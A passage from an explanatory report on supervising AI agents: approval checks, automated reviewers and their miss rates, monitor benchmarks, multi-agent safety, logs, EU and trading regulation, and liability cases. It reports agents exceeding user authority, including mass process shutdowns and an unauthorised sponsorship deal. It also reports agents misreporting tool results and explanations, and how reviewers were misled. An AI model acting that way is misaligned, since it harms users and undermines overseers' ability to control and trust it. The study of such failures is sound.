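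Approval of a plan covers only what the plan mentions. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who described asking an agent for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would write code that always stops at T, when good code would let the user choose how long to stop. Similarly, the refund agent might propose to "check the order, apply the policy and pay the refund", which any clerk would approve, and then misread the 30-day window as 90 days. The agent may also depart from the approved plan.

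### Approving actions one at a time

Approval of each action is in principle the strongest human check, because a person sees the action before it happens and can refuse it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved an even higher share, 713 of the 720 actions in the snapshot. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless, and the value of the check depends on whether users refuse the dangerous ones.

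Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At one point, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

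The reviewer also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and another 800 that testers approved. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone, and missed 110. The testers had no real project to lose, so these results probably understate how careful people are with their own work. But even if developers on real projects caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated reviewer is better.

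A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users in this mode don't see approval requests, so action-by-action approval catches nothing.

### Watching the agent work

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When they found an error midway, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

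Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers felt little need to watch because they had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly. If so, the finding may not hold for agents that run for hours, but watching those agents live also takes much longer. Someone who follows a three-hour task from beginning to end spends three hours in which they might have done some of the work themselves.

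In Anthropic's February study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. People therefore seem to supervise less closely when more can go wrong, though Anthropic could not see any later review by customers in their own systems.

Experienced users interrupt Claude Code fairly often, but not always because they have caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue on their own.

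An agent can also stop to ask a question, so the user doesn't have to watch for the right moment to step in. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has confidently misread a refund policy has no reason to ask.

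### Automated reviewers

Because few people watch their agents and many approve actions by habit, companies that make coding agents have begun using a second model to examine proposed actions and decide whether to allow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor all offer this. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor give approval fatigue as a reason for their company's version.

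Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one design. Actions that only read files run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons at length about the same evidence before deciding.

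The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. At the measured rates, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alarms and miss about seven dangerous actions, while both stages together would raise about 400 and miss 17.

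In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed the benefits. They advise against using the reviewer in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

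Later versions of the reviewer have done better on different tests. It missed 12% of the synthetic cases that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the experiment with paid testers, it missed 11%. The programmer Willison points out that this is still a substantial gap, although he agrees that the reviewer is better than constant requests for approval.

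Evidence from real use also favors the automated reviewer but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users choose their own mode, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

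OpenAI's version reduces the demands on users even more visibly. It refused seven of the 720 actions it reviewed in the snapshot. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users faced three questions instead of 720. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled it and that it does not monitor what the agent does inside the sandbox.

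An automated reviewer uses extra computing and adds a short delay for each action it checks. It is also better at recognising dangerous types of action than mistakes in ordinary ones. If the shop's reviewer receives only the customer's request and a $45 payment, it cannot detect that the coffee grinder was two months old.

### Stopping and rolling back

A stop control can limit the damage from a problem but cannot detect the problem, so its value depends on how soon something else detects it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

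Software can stop an agent without a person stepping in. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and returns the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

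Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. If a shop halts its refund agent after the payment but before the ledger entry, the refund still looks unpaid, and another agent or a clerk may pay it again. Someone has to check which steps took effect before restarting the agent.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier saved state, often called a checkpoint. It works well for code and for databases that the deployer controls. But if a shop's agent starts corrupting orders at ten and the shop notices at noon, restoring the ten o'clock copy also erases two hours of genuine orders. Rolling back also can't recall an email or recover a payment from someone else's bank account.

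### Reviewing the finished work

Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished. How carefully they reviewed it depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line when the code would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code. Whenever they asked the agent to correct something, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed other parts.

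The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They trusted plans and test results, skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although two models can easily make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could read everything.

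A model could help by pointing the reviewer to the decisions that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of this ability with three subsets of 100 software-engineering examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description, and the monitor must find where the code makes an important choice that the description no longer settles. In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each project so that the code no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. The monitor sees only the record before the objection and must identify the decision that the user should have checked.

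Sun and colleagues tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek-V4, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each model worked once from the original files or record and once with the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which links related pieces of evidence using fixed rules, without any model. In a session record, for example, it groups each request with the action that followed and the agent's response. Every piece keeps a reference to its source, so the monitor or a person can check the original. The table gives simple averages of the eight models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

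| Subset | Understanding the decision: original → organised | Locating the evidence: original → organised |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

Organising the evidence helped nearly every model, but more with finding the relevant passage than with understanding it. Even the improved scores are too low for a reviewer to read only what the monitor flags. Developers also can't rely on passing tests to reveal alterations, because every altered project in SilentSwap passes its tests.

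Monitors did worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues found that three of the monitoring models, working from the original records, identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace examples but only 42% of the longest third. Using the organised version raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. Even these results may overstate how well the monitors work, because FeedbackTrace contains only decisions that a user eventually noticed, and decisions that nobody noticed may be harder to find.

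### When several agents share the work

One possible remedy is to add more agents that check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In two programming tasks, the team had one project manager and eight coders. The researchers repeated the tests with five Claude models.

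One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the budget covered only 14 treatments. Since no program could meet both goals, the test measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

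Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study. The programs it built caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built them than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two. On the second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a deployer can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

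Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and note whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Controlling for these behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to four. The coding agents had mostly stayed within their assigned parts, which was sensible for each of them but left nobody responsible for the whole program. This explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

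Several natural remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent, the safety lead, authority to change any part of the program and to have the manager set out the safety requirements in a document. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The document seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the program, though it did not lead them to test more often. These results cover only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, and on the sepsis task a higher safety score also meant higher spending.

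The shop could have the same problem if one agent checks for fraud, another pays and a third writes to the customer. Each may do its part correctly while none checks the 30-day window. Delegation also complicates automated review, because a task from another agent looks like a user's instruction to the agent that receives it. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first, but at that point it can only attach a warning.

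### What a log has to hold

If every earlier check fails and the shop discovers, for example, that its agent paid a $45 refund to the wrong person, someone has to work out what happened. The agent's trace is a good place to start, but an investigator also needs facts that the agent may never have had.

| The log should record | What it tells the shop |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted, under which account and for whom; a login shared by three agents can't settle this |
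| Instruction | What the customer asked, what the shop's standing instructions were and what other text the agent read |
| Permissions | What the agent could do at that moment, since settings may have changed since |
| Tool calls | The exact operation, amount, recipient and time |
| Results | What the payment service returned, including errors |
| Approvals | Who or what approved the payment, and what the approver saw |
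| Model version | Which model and harness were running, so that engineers can try to reproduce the error |

Commercial products already do some of this logging. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* says that OpenAI's logs capture events including user prompts, approval decisions and network activity. The harness and outside services should produce the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. By default, Anthropic's reviewer blocks attempts to disable logging.

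The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A model can generate a plausible reason for an action even when that reason played no part in it, and agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that roughly 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and very confident. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When its engineers included the messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes.

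Zhu and Cai therefore call an outcome verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the records showed only a saved response from earlier and no live request. The agent's reasoning is still worth logging because it can reveal an aim that the actions alone don't show. But investigators should be cautious about relying on any of this evidence, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

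A full log also records details about customers and staff. The refund agent's log would contain customers' addresses, purchases and messages, perhaps including a mention of an illness that explains a late return. It would also show when each clerk worked and what they approved. Anyone who stole the log would get all of this. Two developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study worried about what happens to data, especially customer data, sent to outside AI companies.

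Privacy rules also limit what providers can see. In its February study, Anthropic relied on Claude's classifications because it could not manually inspect the underlying data. It also could not reliably link separate requests from a business customer into a single agent session. So although the provider knows the model best, it may see only fragments of a task. The deployer can see its own ledger but not how the model works.

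A deployer can reduce the loss of privacy by masking card numbers, restricting who may read the log and deleting full conversations sooner than the list of actions. Each measure makes some investigations harder, and early deletion may destroy records that a court or an insurer later asks for.

### Matching methods to failures

| Kind of failure | Methods most likely to catch it | Methods likely to miss it |
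|---|---|---|
| A false statement that a customer relies on | Sampling of conversations; a check against the written policy | Permission limits; general content filters |
| An action outside the agent's authority, such as a $5,000 refund | A limit enforced by the payment service | Review afterwards, which comes too late |
| A poor approach from the outset | Approval of the plan | Approval of single actions, each of which looks reasonable |
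| A dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones | An automated reviewer | A person who has already approved 50 requests |
| A routine action based on a misread rule | A fixed check of dates or amounts; careful review afterwards | An automated reviewer that looks for dangerous types of action |
| Work that passes its tests but departs from the requirements | Review against the requirements, with organised evidence | Approval of the plan; test results |
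| Many small losses | Daily spending limits; review of weekly totals | Any check on one action at a time |
| A problem that falls between several agents | A safety lead with authority over the whole task, plus written safety requirements | Agents' reviews of one another's work |
| A misleading report by the agent | Logs from the harness and outside services | The agent's own summary |

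## Do existing regulations fit software that keeps acting?

Companies mostly choose which of these monitoring methods to use, unless a regulator requires one. The EU's AI Act treats AI largely as a product, which its provider has to assess before release. Financial regulators' rules for automated securities trading concentrate instead on what the software can do while it is running. This software acts all day, and nobody approves each order.

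### How the AI Act classifies agents

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". An AI system under the Act may operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and its outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", so the definition covers both the shop's refund agent and its chatbot.

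The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. The test depends on the system's purpose, so being able to act doesn't in itself make a system high-risk. The refund agent pays out money with nobody watching, but it is probably not high-risk because refunds aren't on the list. A query-answering model that ranks job applicants for a recruiter probably is high-risk, although it only returns a list of names.

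An agent's risk class can change with its task. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide by the industry foundation AAIF, gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. This may turn a low-risk tool into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose agents might try to avoid the high-risk class by not mentioning such uses, but draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would make that harder. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms, and a disclaimer alone is not enough. Classification is still difficult in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

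Some legal duties apply even to agents outside the high-risk class. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 its transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers are subject to the EU's data protection law and its Cyber Resilience Act. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for them to test those models as part of an agent, with tools and scaffolding, and not only with single questions. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

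### What the Act requires once a system is running

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a system that acts unattended should need stronger measures than a drafting tool.

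Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Gardhouse and colleagues find that although providers have to build in or specify oversight measures, no provision clearly obliges deployers to carry out complex ones. Article 26 does require deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could narrow this gap by, for example, stating in the instructions that a person must approve every payment above $200.

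On paper, the Act requires more than a one-time inspection. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant to spotting risks, and whether those include what a person saw before approving a payment. Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems.

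Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Most high-risk systems would have had to comply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas. Systems that fall under product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The legislators mainly cited delays in the technical standards that providers need and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

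Under the European Union's amended rules, systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet these requirements if the design stays the same. Few agents stay the same for long, so whether they remain exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model or tool as a significant change.

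### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but argue, for three reasons, that it fits them badly. Each reason also applies to some extent to query-answering models.

One reason is that the Act assigns duties to a particular model or system largely on the basis of its capabilities or intended use, while an agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later. Suppose the shop lets its refund agent charge customers' stored cards as well as pay refunds. The agent can now do far more damage, but it stays outside the high-risk class because selling coffee machines isn't on the list either. Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the Act's accuracy requirement for presupposing that there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no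 single allocation is clearly correct. This problem is just as serious for a query-answering model that recommends an allocation to an official, whereas the problem of growing permissions mainly concerns agents.

Another reason is that responsibility is divided among several companies. The shop's agent might combine one company's model, another's harness, a third's payment tool and the shop's own settings, and none of the four companies sees the whole system. The Act usually treats independent tool makers as neither model providers nor system providers, so it relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. Providers must report serious incidents only if they can establish a causal link to their system, which is hard when several components contributed.

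The July amendments help in one situation, when a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company then takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to share these if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Chatbots also reach the public through several companies, and a shop that puts one on its website knows as little about the model as a company that deploys an agent. The many-hands criticism therefore applies to both kinds of system, though agents usually involve more outside tools.

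The last reason is that supervisors check systems only at intervals. Authorities learn about systems largely from reports that providers file before release and then update periodically, so they may miss later changes to what an agent can access. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all of its work. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Office may therefore struggle to recruit people who can evaluate agents.

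Periodic reports are also poor at revealing a companion chatbot whose conversations become harmful over several months. This weakness is more serious for agents because they can take many irreversible actions between two reports. No authority could read the traces from every online shop's agents in real time, but a regulator can require the company running an agent to monitor it.

### Can standards and guidance fill the gaps?

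The Act's definitions already include agents, but this doesn't answer the criticism, since Gardhouse and colleagues agree that they do. Defenders of the Act can argue more persuasively that standards and guidance can supply the details. The July amendments call for Commission guidelines on the oversight, logging and deployer duties, and for a template for monitoring plans by September 2027. The guidelines could, for example, interpret "level of autonomy" in Article 14 to mean that a person must approve certain irreversible actions. The amendments also list "Agentic AI" among the specialisms for which assessment bodies can seek official designation.

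However, guidance can only interpret existing duties. It can't add refunds to the list of high-risk areas or turn an independent tool maker into a provider. The standards and codes also leave a lot to the companies. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the relevant standard offers ways to measure accuracy but no pass mark, and the Code of Practice lists safeguards for agents without making them mandatory. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Detailed guidance may eventually solve much of the problem for high-risk agents, but it will do little for agents that move money outside the listed areas.

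### Rules written for software that trades

Trading rules largely avoid the classification problem because they regulate an activity. A firm that sends orders to an exchange must control those orders, whether they come from a person, a simple script or an AI model.

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue, including when their customers trade through that access. These firms must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US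 brokerage industry's own regulator, adds that periodic tests form the basis for this certification. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets out the controls in more detail. Before an investment firm's algorithm sends an order, the firm's systems must check the order's price, value and volume. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. It must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which traders call a kill function. For every order, it must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible.

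### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known failure of such controls came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July on its order router, the system that sends orders to the market. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg since. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

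When orders with that switch reached the eighth server, it began trading without detecting when it had finished. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders from 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

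Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

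Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches will work for agents, because somebody has to specify their triggers in advance, and agents operate in situations that nobody anticipated. The Knight case suggests that automatic limits could partly solve this problem. Nobody at the firm anticipated that a missed server would revive code from 2003, but a limit on total positions could have stopped the orders without anyone knowing the cause. Whoever sets such a limit only has to choose the right quantity to measure.

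Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, so the rule alone was not enough. The SEC found that Knight lacked several of the required controls and that its chief executive's certificate was defective. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings. The case is good evidence of what can happen without automatic limits, but it doesn't show how often firms with proper limits avoid such losses. The loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine was less than 3% of that loss. The loss therefore gave Knight a much stronger reason than the fine to improve its controls. A company whose agent mainly harms customers or strangers has less to lose, unless the law makes it compensate them.

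### What carries over from trading to agents

| Trading control | Equivalent at the refund desk | Where it is hard to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order before it goes out | The payment service refuses refunds above $50 | An email that promises a refund has no amount field to check |
| A limit on the firm's total exposure | A daily ceiling across all of the shop's agents | Deleted files and disclosed secrets have no common unit |
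| Live alerts | A warning when hourly refunds reach twice the usual number | An agent with varied tasks has no usual number |
| Power to cancel all open orders | The shop withdraws the agent's credentials and cancels queued payments | Completed payments and sent messages remain |
| Named responsibility | One manager approves the agent's permissions and limits | Other companies control the model and some of the tools |

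The refund desk is fairly easy to regulate in this way because, like a trading firm, it deals mostly in amounts of money. Trading software has essentially one kind of action, the order, and every order has a price and a quantity. Many agents' actions are not mostly about amounts of money. In the Davos sponsorship, for example, a spending limit at the bank would have blocked the payment but not the agreement.

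Trading also passes through a small number of venues, and US rules make the brokers who control access to them responsible for the orders they let through. An agent may use hundreds of unrelated websites and services, so there is no single place to check or cancel its actions. Banks, payment services and cloud companies come closest to providing one, because they can refuse a transaction whatever the agent's goal. Regulators could start by requiring limits at these companies, but this would not cover an agent that does harm through ordinary messages.

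Most agents are easier to supervise than trading software in one respect, because they act far more slowly. A clerk who receives an alert about unusual refunds may have time to stop the agent after a handful of payments, while Knight's router sent thousands of orders roughly every second. But the clerk still has to notice the alert, and Knight's staff left 97 emails unread, so companies should probably connect the most important limits to an automatic stop.

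The two kinds of rule can also work together. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank that deploys a high-risk system fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly recommend that lawmakers look to contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern the settings where agents act. A payments regulator could then set spending limits for agents that make payments, while the AI Act continued to cover the design of systems for hiring or education. This would suit agents with one main job better than general assistants, whose tasks might fall under several regulators.

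### Official guidance written for agents

Some authorities have begun to address agents directly, mostly without creating new duties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to assess risks before deployment, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and assign responsibility to people. It also asks them to decide which actions need human approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It recommends that they test agents before release, monitor them afterwards, and give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

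These recommendations depend on what an agent can do, so they would cover the refund desk, which the AI Act's high-risk rules probably miss. Like the trading rules, they emphasise setting limits and naming who is responsible. However, organisations choose the limits themselves, and the framework does not penalise companies that ignore it.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail financial services. The review imposes no requirements on firms. The authority has generally applied its existing rules to AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers regime makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a business. A British bank that lets an agent move customers' money should therefore already have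 an executive who is accountable to the regulator for how the bank controls it.

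## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm?

A regulator can penalise a bank whose agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, but to get the money back, the customer usually needs private law. It lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever is responsible. Courts have ruled on very few claims about AI agents, but a well-known ruling on a chatbot helps to show why claims about agents are likely to be harder than claims about chatbots.

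### A wrong answer and an unwanted sponsorship

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

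In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity when it was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

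The tribunal needed only a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, not an explanation of how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never gave. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

The Davos sponsorship is a harder case. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report, identifies the user as Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco. His agent used Tasklet, a platform built by another startup, Shortwave. After negotiating with a Swiss businessman, the agent agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship (about US$31,000) against Heyneman's instructions. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

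The organisers might have sued Heyneman for the fee, and if they had won, he might have tried to recover it from Shortwave. Both claims depend on whether he had authorised the agent to commit him to a payment and on who chose the sponsorship, since Heyneman set the goal and the agent picked the means. A court would probably also ask whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome. Shortwave's chief executive told the *Times* that users might let a bot draft any number of emails but stop it from sending any without checking first. This suggests the company knew unsupervised messages could cause trouble, but a user who lets software negotiate overnight can probably foresee that too.

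### Did the agent have authority to agree?

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that agency law will be one of the most important frameworks for disputes over harm caused by AI agents. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, known as the principal. A principal is normally bound by a contract that their representative had authority to make.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to customer-service bots by distinguishing actual authority, which is what the business has allowed the bot to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business has led customers to believe it can do. A shop could therefore have to honour a refund that its bot promised above the shop's $50 limit, if a reasonable customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

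Heyneman's agent had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. Apparent authority is less clear. He had let the agent contact people on his behalf, which might lead them to assume it could make deals. But a careful seller would probably ask the founder of a tiny company to confirm a $31,000 commitment, especially if the seller knew the messages came from software.

The lack of human review would not by itself free a user from a contract made by an AI agent. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. A human go-between who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side, but an AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the user, the other party or a company that supplied the agent.

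### Whose act is it?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

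Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, with the agent's help, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

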